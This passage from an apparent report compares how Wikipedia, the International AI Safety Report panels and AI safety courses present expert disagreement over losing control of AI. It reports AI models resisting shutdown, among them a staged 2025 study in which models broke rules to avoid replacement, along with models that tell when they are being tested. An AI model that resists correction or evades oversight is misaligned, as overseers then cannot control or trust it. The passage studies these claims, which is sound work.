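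By late 2026 the article contained plenty of criticism. Its opening paragraph cited LeCun, who argues that superintelligent machines will have no intrinsic desire for self-preservation unless somebody programs it in. Further down, the article gave Russell's counterargument that a machine told to fetch coffee has a reason to stay on, because it can't fetch coffee if it is switched off.

The article also covers other sceptics' arguments. The economist Robin Hanson finds a sudden intelligence explosion implausible, because one AI would have to become far better at software innovation than the rest of the world combined. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as bias and data theft. In September 2026, Etzioni said he was more worried about a virus escaping from a laboratory than an AI. A newcomer who reads the whole article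 will understand the sceptics better than one who reads only AISafety.info's pages on expert concern.

The opening paragraph is less careful. Editors first write that "it has been hypothesized" that progress towards superintelligence "will lead to" extinction or another irreversible catastrophe, without naming anyone who holds this view. "Will" is also stronger than what many worried researchers believe. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whose warning appears later in the article, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Editors then use "many researchers believe", the kind of phrase the policy discourages, to introduce the claim that a superintelligent machine would resist being switched off.

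They also state as fact that aligning a superintelligence with the full breadth of human values would be extremely challenging. The footnote cites a textbook co-written by Russell, one of the best-known people who worry about AI risk. Some of the sceptics listed in the alignment article dispute the claim, so under Wikipedia's rules it should be attributed by name.

Editors can give every view its proper share of space and still misdescribe some of them. The article reports that most of 2,778 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 believed AGI would arrive by 2040. This appears to be the AI Impacts survey, in which even the earlier of the two median dates was 2047. The article also says that sceptics consider regulation unnecessary because they believe no existential risk exists, but it quotes the sceptic Martin Ford, who thinks the odds may be very low but that the danger should still be taken seriously.

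Three Wikipedia articles therefore describe loss of control differently, though all are subject to the same rules. One calls it speculative, another calls it a hypothesis, and a third says that future systems are expected to seek power.

### Proportion to which sources?

These inconsistencies are partly ordinary sloppiness, which an editor could fix quickly. A harder problem is that proportion depends on which sources count. Wikipedia's no original research policy ranks peer-reviewed journals, university-press books, university textbooks and mainstream newspapers among the most reliable sources. Self-published material generally does not qualify. This ranking works well for a mature science debated in journals, but much of the debate about AI risk takes place in preprints, on internet forums and in documents that AI companies publish about their own models.

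If editors apply the ranking strictly, a newspaper's one-line quotation from a researcher can outrank the researcher's own forty-page argument. This helps explain why so many sceptics on Wikipedia appear as quotable remarks. The footnote for LeCun's point about self-preservation cites a 2017 *Vanity Fair* feature about Elon Musk. The article on existential risk also includes the sceptic Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at 0%. Huang is easy to source because he is famous and widely reported, but he also sells the chips that AI companies use. Wikipedia's rules advise editors to summarise people engaged in a heated dispute rather than quote them, which would help here if the editor could find a published argument to summarise.

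Relaxing the ranking creates a different problem. The opening paragraph on existential risk cites Anthropic's own account of a 2025 study in which AI models broke laws and disobeyed commands to avoid being replaced, but it omits that the researchers staged these scenarios in simulation. Under the policy, editors can use a study's own report for simple descriptions of what the researchers did, but they need an independent source for any interpretation. Without an independent source, a newcomer could easily think the events happened in a real office.

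Admitting more preprints and company reports would probably also favour the worried side. AI labs and safety nonprofits publish a great deal about loss of control, while people who think the danger is imaginary have little reason to write papers about it, and most of them work on other things. An editor who measured prominence by counting publications could therefore exaggerate how common the worry is among experts. Counting newspaper quotations would favour famous people. Neither count measures how common each view is among experts, so an article can give every view its due weight and still leave readers with an inaccurate picture of what experts believe.

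Nelson suggested a workable compromise during the alignment rewrite. Editors would accept uncontroversial information from a self-published paper by recognised experts, but would want an independent source before describing the experts' own proposal. The rule makes sense for technical background, but it helps less with the two disputed claims because almost nothing about them is uncontroversial.

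### Letting one author do the weighing

Signed encyclopedias let one person decide how much weight to give each view. At the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, a specialist writes each entry and is responsible for keeping it current, and referees check it. The author may draw a new conclusion from two sources or call a popular argument weak, both of which Wikipedia forbids. The author also doesn't have to rank a journal article above a preprint that has the better argument.

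The philosopher Vincent C. Müller wrote the encyclopedia's 2020 entry on the ethics of AI and robotics. He covers ten debates, starting with privacy and manipulation, including bias and employment, and ending with superintelligence and existential risk. The order implies a judgement about what matters. Readers know the judgement is Müller's, so they can look up his other work and take his views into account. To learn as much about who shaped the article on alignment, they would have to read years of edits and talk-page threads by people who often use pseudonyms.

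The disadvantage is that one author's misjudgement becomes the encyclopedia's. An earlier version of *Britannica*'s article on artificial intelligence, by the philosopher B. J. Copeland, stated that even a machine with the overall intelligence of a cockroach was proving elusive. Copeland knew the subject well, and many experts would have agreed with him at the time. But a reader who thought the sentence was out of date couldn't edit it directly.

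### Do mixed groups of editors write better articles?

Wikipedia relies on people with different views correcting each other. Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues tested this idea in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2019) by analysing millions of edits to articles on politics, social issues and science. They inferred each editor's leaning from how much they contributed to conservative and to liberal articles, and measured quality on Wikipedia's scale, which runs from "stub" to "featured article". Balanced groups of strongly liberal and strongly conservative editors produced better articles than groups who all leaned the same way. The effect was clearest for politics but also appeared in science. On the talk pages, the mixed groups argued at greater length than moderates did, stayed closer to the substance, and appealed more often to Wikipedia's policies.

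In *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (2018), Greenstein and Zhu compared crowd-written articles from Wikipedia with expert-written articles from *Britannica*, using nearly 4,000 pairs on the same topics in American politics. They looked for phrases that members of Congress from one party use much more than members of the other. Wikipedia's articles leaned further towards the Democrats and were more slanted overall, but the gap narrowed as they went through more revisions. Wikipedia's articles were also longer, which gave them more room for loaded phrases, and per word the two encyclopedias hardly differed.

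These results are encouraging for Wikipedia, but they only partly carry over to AI risk. Both studies compare left with right, and the dispute over loss of control does not follow party lines. Nobody has a list of phrases that reliably distinguishes people who fear losing control of AI from those who don't, though someone could probably compile one. Articles are rated on sourcing, structure and coverage, so one can score well and still misstate what experts believe. The studies are also observational, and controversial subjects may attract more diligent editors as well as more varied ones.

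The larger problem is that Shi and colleagues found a benefit from balanced groups, but the group that rewrote the alignment article was not balanced. Thousands of further revisions by people who agree with each other might not have the effect that Greenstein and Zhu found. Outside criticism did help. After the complaint about preprints, SoerenMind cut the weakly supported claims and thanked the critic on the Wikipedia talk page, saying the objection had improved the article.

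## Expert panels that record agreement and dissent

The organisers of an expert panel can bring together people with different views before anyone starts writing, and ask them for a consensus report. Wikipedia can't choose its editors, so an article's contributors may mostly agree. The best-known panel report on AI risk is a review of the science that governments agreed to support at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award for computer science, has chaired all three editions: an interim report in May 2024 and full reports in January 2025 and February 2026.

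A panel is useful because critics can challenge a sentence before it reaches the reader. Contributors to the January 2025 International AI Safety Report included Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks the danger is grave. They also included Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who consider estimates of existential risk too unreliable to guide policy, and Tamay Besiroglu, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. If such a group lets a sentence about loss of control stand, a newcomer has some reason to trust it, though a limited one, because the report opens with a disclaimer that the text does not represent the views of any individual contributor.

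### Who writes and who decides

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first report. Each country at the summit nominates a member of an Expert Advisory Panel, and the United Nations adds another. Members meet at least twice per edition and comment on drafts, but they do not write the text. The chair appoints the writers and senior advisers to guide them, and has the final say on the report's scope and wording.

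Writers must state clearly where experts agree and explain where and why experts in the wider field disagree. They must therefore include a dispute even if nobody on the panel takes part in it. They may cite papers that have not been peer reviewed, so they avoid Wikipedia's difficulty with preprints. They make no policy recommendations.

When panel members disagree, the chair and a secretariat hosted by the UK's AI Safety Institute first look for wording everyone can accept. If meetings don't produce it, the chair decides. Members then see a near-final version, and anyone who still objects can ask for a differing view to appear in a footnote or an appendix.

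Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, praised the interim report but pointed out that the UK had set these procedures on its own and given the chair full editorial control. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the procedures as agreed by the chair and the panel, so the members may have accepted them later. Either way, Bengio, the chair, is one of the best-known people warning about loss of control, and he has final say over how the report describes those who doubt it.

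Companies and governments have less power over the text. Bengio (2024) explained in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the interim process had excluded private companies to avoid conflicts of interest. By January 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were among the reviewers. Companies and governments both commented on drafts, so the UK government's claim that neither influenced the content is fair only if it means that neither could overrule the writers.

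Only panel members, whom governments and international bodies nominate, can have a dissent printed. Some of them are officials, such as the member from the US Department of Commerce. Writers and senior advisers, who include many of the researchers with the most developed views on AI risk, do not have this option. If Narayanan had thought that a passage exaggerated the danger, or Hinton that it played the danger down, neither could have had a dissent printed. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, the sceptics whom other explainers mention most, were neither writers nor senior advisers for any edition.

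### One page of dissent

The interim report has a single page of differing views, and both entries come from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee to the 32-member panel. He first objected that the report's general tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that the text described the future as open, but thought its language could suggest a bleak outlook whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might take less notice of the report as a result.

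Seoighe also asked that future editions assess how generative AI affects education, democracy and the information people rely on, and that they cover regulation as well as technical fixes. He wanted more on human rights assessments, which examine a system's effects on people's rights before anyone builds or deploys it, and called their absence a significant omission.

Neither entry disputes a factual claim. They are useful because they show newcomers that at least one insider found the report too gloomy. But the complaint appears on page 86, after the conclusion, with no example of the gloomy language and no reply from the writers. Readers who want to know whether Seoighe was right have to reread the report and judge its tone themselves.

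No panel member used the page to object that the text overstated or understated the likelihood of loss of control, even though Bengio's team called that likelihood "highly contentious". This is probably because the main text already reported the split, which left both sides little to object to. Printed dissents are therefore a poor guide to how much experts disagree. They show where a panel member thought the text was unfair or incomplete and felt strongly enough to sign an objection.

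The two later editions have no section of differing views. Members could still record a dissent in January 2025, because the 2024 rules also covered that edition, and Seoighe was still on the panel. The International AI Safety Report says that its contributors continued to disagree on questions "minor and major". Readers can't tell from the published text why no dissent was printed. Perhaps the writers had dealt with every objection that a member cared enough to print, or perhaps signing a dissent seemed undiplomatic.

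The option to print dissents may have gone by 2026. The government had planned to review its rules before any further reports, and Bengio and colleagues do not mention printed dissents when they describe how they produced the February 2026 edition. They write that the panel gave "technical feedback only" and that the writers used reviewers' comments where appropriate. The United States, which had a member on the earlier panels, is not on the edition's list of nominating countries, though the list may be incomplete.

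### Three descriptions of the same dispute

Most of what a newcomer learns about disagreement therefore depends on how the writers word the main text. Their description of loss of control has changed with each edition.

| Edition | What loss of control means | What experts think of its likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Society can no longer meaningfully restrain advanced AI agents, even once the harm is clear | Some find it implausible, some likely, and some unlikely but serious enough to consider |
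| January 2025 | AI systems escape everyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it | Some find it implausible, some likely, and some a "modest-likelihood" risk that is serious enough to consider |
| February 2026 | AI systems escape everyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly | Some find it implausible, and others likely enough to merit attention because it could be so severe |

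The middle group's "low-likelihood" risk in the first edition became a "modest-likelihood" risk in the second. That sounds like a higher estimate, but the key points that introduce the topic do not explain whether experts had changed their minds or only the wording had changed.

The 2026 wording loses more information because it now puts people who think loss of control is likely in the same group as everyone who thinks the risk merits attention. That group would probably include both Ben Garfinkel, who estimates existential risk at 0.4%, and Hinton, whose personal estimate is more than 50%. A newcomer could easily picture a dispute between people who dismiss the risk and people who think it is small but serious, and never learn that some experts expect loss of control to happen. The summaries also omit the size of each group.

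The definitions also make it hard to compare editions. In 2025 the writers separated "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, from a "passive" kind, in which people hand over decisions and stop checking them. They focused on the active kind, and in 2026 they covered the passive kind mostly in a section on human autonomy. An expert who expects people to become dependent on AI systems, but doesn't expect those systems to resist them, might call loss of control likely if the definition includes the passive kind and implausible if it doesn't.

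Bengio and colleagues have become better at explaining why experts disagree about the risk of losing control of AI. In 2024, they said the dispute was hard to resolve because there was no agreed method for estimating the risk. By 2026, they had traced it to different expectations about AI's abilities, behaviour and deployment, the three conditions they name for losing control. A newcomer can use these conditions to work out what evidence would change their mind. Someone who thinks AI will never be capable enough to escape control needs different evidence from someone who trusts companies to keep it away from power grids.

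The writers also show clearly what an argument depends on. In the interim edition, they describe mathematical models in which many AI agents with a goal seek power and avoid being switched off, because both help them achieve that goal. They point out that most of this research assumes a randomly chosen goal, whereas developers have considerable influence over the goals a real system acquires. They add that early experiments under more realistic conditions gave weak support to the worry.

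Their summaries are less helpful about who holds each view. Wikipedia's editors are supposed to name the people behind a disputed opinion, but the panel's writers usually refer to "some experts" and add numbered references. In the 2025 edition they credit Stuart Russell's coffee example to "one researcher", so a newcomer who doesn't look up the reference won't know that it comes from one of the edition's senior advisers.

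Points of agreement are much clearer. In 2024 the writers reported "broad agreement" that existing AI systems posed no significant risk of loss of control. In 2026 they stated as their own view that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, though they found early signs of some of those capabilities.

Many newcomers will see a panel's findings only in the news. Information Age's *Experts warn of AI dangers in major new report* puts the warning in its headline, but it also quotes the 2025 edition as saying that some experts expect severe risks within a few years and others think they are decades away. Journalists can easily pass on a disagreement when a report states it in one plain sentence.

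### A narrower report in 2026

Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped the 2025 sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, and no longer have separate sections on market concentration or the gap between countries in AI research. Their reasons are that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest and that a new United Nations panel would cover the wider effects.

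The writers also cited outside forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked people how likely it was that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. These figures are more informative than "experts disagree", and the writers could report them without the panel having to agree on its own number. They give no such figures in their summary of views on loss of control, where opinions differ most.

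The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, supplied four scenarios for 2030, each with a historical parallel:

- Progress stalls, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960. AI systems do tasks that take people hours, but remain unreliable and need a lot of help.
- Progress slows, as the discovery of antibiotics did after the 1960s. The systems become useful assistants that can't easily learn new skills.
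- Progress continues at its recent pace, as computer chips improved for five decades. The systems complete many professional tasks that would take a person a month.
- Progress accelerates, as DNA sequencing did from 2000 to 2020. The systems match or surpass people at cognitive tasks, though they still lag at most physical ones.

All four scenarios are plausible, according to the OECD's analysis. Presenting them side by side is a good way to show that informed people expect very different futures, and readers can learn from the pathway described for each what to watch for, such as a sharp fall in investment. But the analysis gives no probabilities, so a newcomer may assume that the four are equally likely. All four could be worth describing even if hardly any expert thought them equally likely.

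Narrowing the scope left unresolved the dispute between AlgorithmWatch and AISafety.info over which harms deserve the most attention. In 2025 a newcomer could compare the evidence for bias and loss of control in one document, but a reader of the 2026 edition would have to find another report to do so. Seoighe had asked for more on society and human rights. Two editions later, the writers had added the section on human autonomy and another on how society can recover from AI-related harm, but they had largely left human rights to others.

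Pouget and colleagues had anticipated this dilemma. They warned that a narrow report could seem to rank the risks of advanced AI above everything else and frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on the technology. A broad report would give members more to disagree about, and countries such as the UK and the US might fear that it diluted the discussion of risk. They recommended producing both a slower, broader report from the United Nations and a fast, technical one led by independent scientists.

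The 2026 edition fits that plan, and its writers are open about what they left out. Their choice also helps newcomers, because the remaining disagreements are mostly about facts and forecasts, which evidence can eventually resolve, while a dispute over priorities also depends on values. But people who read only one report may conclude that experts regard the missing subjects as minor.

### Does consensus hide the extremes?

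No government can veto a sentence in Bengio's reports, but governments have much more control over those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Scientists write a long technical report, and representatives of 195 member states then approve its summary for policymakers line by line. Pouget and colleagues think this process helps findings enter national and international policy because governments have already accepted them, but a full cycle takes five to seven years. They also note that critics accuse the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise.

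Other critics think that scientists would leave out or play down extreme possibilities even if governments were not involved. In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues discussed the IPCC's forecast of a sea level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice sheets, which scientists could not yet model well. Oppenheimer and his colleagues argued that policymakers needed to hear about the more extreme possibilities that a consensus may exclude or play down.

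In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Brysse and colleagues looked back at earlier predictions and found that scientists had tended to underestimate the effects of warming. They blamed professional values such as restraint and scepticism, which lead scientists to demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a mild one.

Defenders of the IPCC can reasonably reply that the 2007 summary warned that larger rises in sea level were possible, and that it gave no upper limit because its writers understood the ice too poorly to calculate one. Inventing a number would have given readers false confidence. The IPCC's mistakes have also not all been on the cautious side, since one chapter in the same round of reports wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. And a consensus process can include extreme possibilities. In 2021, governments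 approved an IPCC summary saying that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high.

But a written warning is easy to overlook beside a range in centimetres. Oppenheimer and colleagues' criticism still holds for readers who remember the figure of 59 centimetres but not the warning about ice.

If Brysse and colleagues are right, keeping governments away from the text protects Bengio's panel from political compromise but not from scientists' own caution. The panel does state the worst case for loss of control, mentioning human extinction in both full reports. Its treatment of jobs is closer to what the critics describe. In the 2024 interim edition, Bengio's team wrote that economists considered a dramatic fall in the demand for human labour "relatively fringe". In 2025 the writers called similar claims "controversial", and in 2026 they simply reported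 that some economists argue for them. Someone who read only the interim edition might have dismissed an idea that the writers treated as a normal part of the debate less than two years later.

"Fringe" may still have accurately described what economists thought in 2024. A panel that reports expert opinion correctly will sometimes make an unpopular view look weaker than it turns out to be. Wikipedia's due weight policy has the same effect. Writers can reduce the problem by giving the reasons for a minority view along with how many experts hold it.

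### Agreement on what to study

Experts who disagree about the size of a risk may still agree on how to investigate it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) presents the results of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. The priorities on loss of control include tests that still work when an AI system can tell it is being tested, and ways for people to check the oversight that developers now delegate to AI.

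A sceptic who expects the tests to show that the danger is small can support this work, and so can a worried researcher who expects the opposite. Rival companies and countries can support it too, because sharing safety research often gives away little competitive advantage. A list of agreed research priorities is useful to a newcomer because it shows which evidence experts on both sides want.

The title could mislead someone who reads no further, because a "consensus on AI safety" sounds like agreement about how dangerous AI is. But Casper and Mindermann claim agreement only on research priorities. The contributors had also come to a meeting about AI safety, so few of them are likely to think the subject is a waste of time.

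The Singapore document isn't independent support for Bengio's reports either. Bengio and Russell sat on its steering committee, Casper has written for all three editions of the panel's report, and Mindermann was scientific lead of the 2025 edition. They designed the Singapore document as a companion to the panel's work. A newcomer therefore learns less from agreement between the two than from agreement between separate groups.

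### Dissent at the United Nations

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested rules for handling dissent while the United Nations was still negotiating the panel. A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to governments or industry would write an annual report and include "all credible positions" on each issue. A council of 40 member states would then review it. Any state could add a footnote recording its dissent, but the council would need a two-thirds vote to change the text, or to approve the report if it could not reach consensus.

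If all 40 states vote, a two-thirds majority is 27. One government could not hold up publication alone, as it can under the IPCC's consensus rule, but 14 together could block an amendment or the whole report. Morse and colleagues compare the footnotes to the reservations that states attach to treaties. They accept some political influence because they think governments will take more notice of a report they have approved, and because an annual report leaves no time for line-by-line negotiation.

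Unlike Seoighe's page, footnotes from governments would show newcomers exactly which sentence someone disputed. But a state might object because its scientists read the evidence differently or because the finding was bad for its AI industry, and the footnote might look the same in both cases. The rule about credible positions would probably help readers more, though the experts would still have to decide which positions are credible.

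In August 2025, the General Assembly chose a simpler structure, a single panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends the experts and the Assembly appoints them, so governments have a say in who writes the reports. But no council of states votes on the wording or adds footnotes, so readers will depend mainly on the panel's own text to learn where its members disagree, as they do with Bengio's reports.

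## Courses and textbooks that let learners compare views

Unlike a panel, which has to find wording its members can accept, a teacher can give students the strongest text from each side and let them argue about it. These students should judge better than students who hear only the verdict, because they learn what each conclusion depends on. When new evidence arrives, they can work out which side it supports without waiting for experts to issue a new verdict.

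Courses also give learners more time than FAQs do. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, offers a free 25-hour online introduction called *AGI Strategy*. In each of its five units, participants read and write for three hours, then discuss the material for two hours with about eight other people. They have time to read a detailed argument from each side if the reading list includes both.

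### What is on the reading lists

One rough test is to count the readings, topics and chapters whose main purpose is to argue that people will probably keep control of AI, or that the most dramatic changes are far off. The courses below include BlueDot's, the student-run *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) from MIT AI Alignment, and Boaz Barak's *CS 2881R* (2025), a graduate course at Harvard. Eleni Angelou described a philosophy course in *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)* (2023), and a participant described a six-week programme in *Reflections on Lens Academy*. The textbook is *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety.

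| Course or book | Material against the main risk claims | Where it comes |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, *AGI Strategy* (September 2026) | One part, "Examining the objections" | 17th of the 18 parts before the final unit |
| BlueDot Impact, *Technical AI Safety* (January 2026) | None of the ten readings in the opening unit | – |
| MIT AI Alignment | None of the eight weekly topics | – |
| Barak | Two readings | First reading of the first week; optional reading for the sixth lecture |
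| Angelou | None of the 34 required readings | – |
| Lens Academy | None in the main text, a single book | – |
| Hendrycks | None of the eight chapters | – |

The counts are based mostly on titles and outlines, so some of these materials may discuss objections that their titles don't mention. A low count is also not always a fault. *Technical AI Safety* teaches methods such as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), and BlueDot strongly recommends taking *AGI Strategy* first. The absence of sceptics matters more in *AGI Strategy*, because most of BlueDot's participants start there.

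### A course that opens with the disagreement

Barak comes closest to the ideal. His *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* tells prospective students that there is "significant disagreement" about how much AI will change the world and whether the changes will be good. He illustrates this with nine scenarios for the next decade, including stagnation, mass unemployment, utopia and a catastrophe that kills up to seven billion people.

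The range is more useful than the figures. The world economy grows by 19.8% over the decade if AI stagnates and shrinks by 30% in the catastrophe. OpenAI's o3 model produced these numbers by interpreting various people's predictions, and Barak warns that those people never gave the numbers themselves. A student who misses the warning could easily mistake a figure as precise as 19.8% for somebody's forecast.

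Three students, Jay, Natalia and Atticus, wrote up the course's first week in *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*. They first read Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI will spread slowly through society, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and that people can keep it under control as a tool. They also read *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems improve themselves until they far surpass people. *AI 2027* objects that AI is unlike electricity or the internet because it can speed up its own development.

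In class, someone objected that *AI 2027* ignores how long people take to adopt new technology. Atticus replied that the danger in the scenario comes from competition and from AI that companies may use only inside their own labs, so it doesn't depend on public adoption. This is a crux because a student could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about hospitals and banks and still worry about what happens inside a lab.

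Barak's lecture distinguished definitions of AGI based on what AI can do from definitions based on its effects, such as replacing half of all remote jobs. AI could meet the first kind of definition many years before the second. Similarly, the first mass-produced electric car appeared in 1996, but it took another 20 years for a significant number of people to drive one.

The students also questioned the worried side's evidence. METR measures AI progress by how long a task takes a person, and the class pointed out that some long tasks are merely tedious. Newcomers who have made that objection will probably read graphs of AI progress more carefully.

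However, the two sides did not have equal chances to reply. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, answered a question about why the scenario's recommendations did not put chip export controls first. The students' notes include a fairly strong criticism of Narayanan and Kapoor's view from the *AI 2027* team, but no reply from either of them.

Sceptics are also scarce later in the course. For the lecture on whether AI could rapidly improve itself, Barak listed 13 resources. Judging by the titles, only Julian Schrittwieser's "The Case Against the Singularity" (2020) argues against the idea, and it was not among the four texts students had to read beforehand. Barak also listed Schrittwieser's "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again" (2025), which argues that people keep underestimating AI progress.

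### The trouble with finding speakers

Barak works part time on alignment at OpenAI and told students about the conflict of interest on the course page. After the first four lectures, he wrote in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* that he was trying to find a variety of speakers, but that people from OpenAI were easier to get. He wasn't sure how well he was handling the problem. When a commenter suggested sending cold emails, he listed seven confirmed speakers from other organisations.

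The course schedule names ten guests: four from OpenAI, three from Anthropic, one from Google DeepMind, and one each from Redwood Research and Apollo Research, which study how AI systems might deceive people or escape their control. Barak's list also includes someone from METR.

Barak's visiting speakers varied mainly in where they worked. Researchers at rival companies may disagree about a great deal, and some may think catastrophe very unlikely, but all have chosen to work on AI or its safety. One session with Narayanan or Kapoor would probably have shown students more of the disagreement than another visitor from a lab. Barak had a fair reason not to invite everyone, since he wanted each lecture to build on earlier ones and didn't want visitors giving their usual talks.

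### One curriculum, many copies

BlueDot added "Examining the objections" to its *AGI Strategy* course some time after April 2026, when the course outline had no such part. It comes late in the unit on how to respond to AI risk, after units on the race to build AGI, the causes of AI progress and the ways AI could do harm. Participants give their own assessment in the next part, while the objections are fresh in their minds, but by then they have spent most of the course working from the view that the objections challenge. Since that unit is about strategies, some of the objections may be to particular plans and not to the claim that AI is dangerous.

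The readings on danger in BlueDot's course are one-sided. In March 2026, the core list for mapping threats had five texts, including Holden Karnofsky's "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined" and a paper on how a small group could use AI to seize power. None had a sceptical title; the closest was a question about the "real risk" of AI-assisted bioterrorism. The course's web page quotes four leaders, including the heads of Anthropic and Google, each of whom predicts enormous change or warns of danger.

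BlueDot Impact teaches through disagreement. Its *Frontier AI Governance* has parts called "Face off" and "Argue it out (with yourself)". In *Grappling with the Intelligence Explosion*, BlueDot gives learners competing models of what would happen if AI automated research, and asks them to look for places where a shortage of people or computing power would still slow progress. An older BlueDot unit paired Eliezer Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" with Paul Christiano's reply. Christiano is more hopeful than Yudkowsky, but his estimates of the chance of disaster are far above those of most superforecasters. Learners who read only these two would get a good picture of a dispute among worried people, but might mistake it for the whole debate.

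A gap in BlueDot's reading list can spread to other groups' courses. Landes (2026) explains in *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)* that any group may use and adapt the curricula if it credits BlueDot and runs the course under its own name. TAISI, a student group in Toronto, describes its curriculum as "(almost) a copy" of BlueDot's alignment course. Copying saves volunteers a lot of work, and beginners probably get better readings than a busy student would choose alone. But a newcomer who takes similar courses at two universities hasn't heard from two independent sources.

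Other reading groups have the same gap. MIT AI Alignment's curriculum covers topics from AGI forecasts to deception, power-seeking and careers in safety, and the summer 2026 version is much the same. *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* (2025) lists every reading, with more than 30 core items after an optional introduction to machine learning. None of their titles suggests an argument against the main risk claims. Several of the readings criticise safety techniques, which teaches scepticism about the proposed solutions but not about the risks themselves.

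### A philosophy course, a single book and a textbook

Angelou wanted an alternative to the standard curriculum for students who knew nothing about AI. She drew on philosophy and on science and technology studies, which examines how societies shape and respond to inventions. Her students read Sheila Jasanoff on responsibility for risky technologies, and a paper that applies to AI the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some complex systems are bound to fail occasionally. They also read Daniel Dennett on machine consciousness and Marcus Hutter on whether intelligence can "explode".

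These texts give students other ways to think about risk, but they don't argue that the danger is small. Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the worry famous, appears in four of the 15 weeks. A commenter who mostly agreed with Angelou's side asked whether students could tell uncontroversial facts from claims that other faculty members might consider crazy. Another suggested including articles by Yann LeCun and others throughout the course. Someone replied that the best arguments should come first, however influential a critic is. That is a good rule for choosing arguments, but students also need to know what influential experts think, even when those experts argue badly.

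Lens Academy builds its introductory programme around a single book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its founder said that the academy's other courses use dozens of separate resources, and that this book, though imperfect, makes a fairly compelling introductory case that AI could take over. A participant found that using one text gave the discussions a "clear intellectual backbone", whereas a collection of articles might have left only isolated facts.

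The teaching method encourages more doubt than the choice of book suggests. After each chapter, participants write down what they remember without looking back, then say which claims they doubted and which assumptions they noticed. An AI tutor comments on their reasoning. This is good practice, and few FAQs include anything similar. But beginners can raise only the doubts that occur to them, and a specialist who disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares will have thought of better ones. Assigning one of the published replies to the book would introduce participants to such objections and add perhaps an hour to the course.

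Hendrycks opens his textbook with a chapter on catastrophic risks from malicious use, an AI race, accidents in organisations and "rogue AIs", and explains how AI works in the second chapter. Readers therefore see the conclusion before they have the technical knowledge to question it. They do learn early why the rest matters, and Hendrycks gives more space than most writers to institutions, economics and conflict. The *AI Safety Atlas*, an online textbook from the French centre CeSIA, instead covers what AI can do before covering its risks.

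Hendrycks's book carefully compares rival views on ethics, with sections on wellbeing, preferences, fairness and what to do when moral theories conflict. No chapter does the same for the likelihood of catastrophe. Some people on the accompanying course have made such comparisons themselves, including one who wrote a final project on the debate over whether AI systems really reason. Fields Academy's graduate course *Mathematics for AI Safety* suggests the book as reading.

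### Are there enough serious sceptical texts?

Organisers can reply that they would assign good sceptical texts if more people wrote them. In 2023 Michael Nielsen reported that the best writing by people worried about superintelligence was deeper than anything he had found arguing that its risks are mostly of ordinary kinds that people know how to handle. He thought this unsurprising, since few people want to write a whole book arguing that disaster is not coming. He recommended three shorter pieces. Yann LeCun co-wrote one, and the other two are by Katja Grace and David Krueger, who both take the danger seriously.

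The complaint was reasonable then, but it did not justify assigning nothing. Grace's "Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case" had come out in 2022, and in June 2023, two months before Angelou's course began, Arjun Ramani and Zhendong Wang published a sceptical article on whether AI would transform the economy.

The complaint is much weaker now that *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, sets out a full alternative rather than just a list of objections. Narayanan and Kapoor present their view as a description of today's AI, a prediction about its future and a recommendation for how to treat it. They accept that AI may matter as much as electricity, but argue that keeping control of it doesn't require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They favour making society more resilient over trying to stop the technology from spreading, because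 such restrictions could reduce competition and leave society more fragile. A teacher can compare the paper with *AI 2027* without having to construct the sceptics' case.

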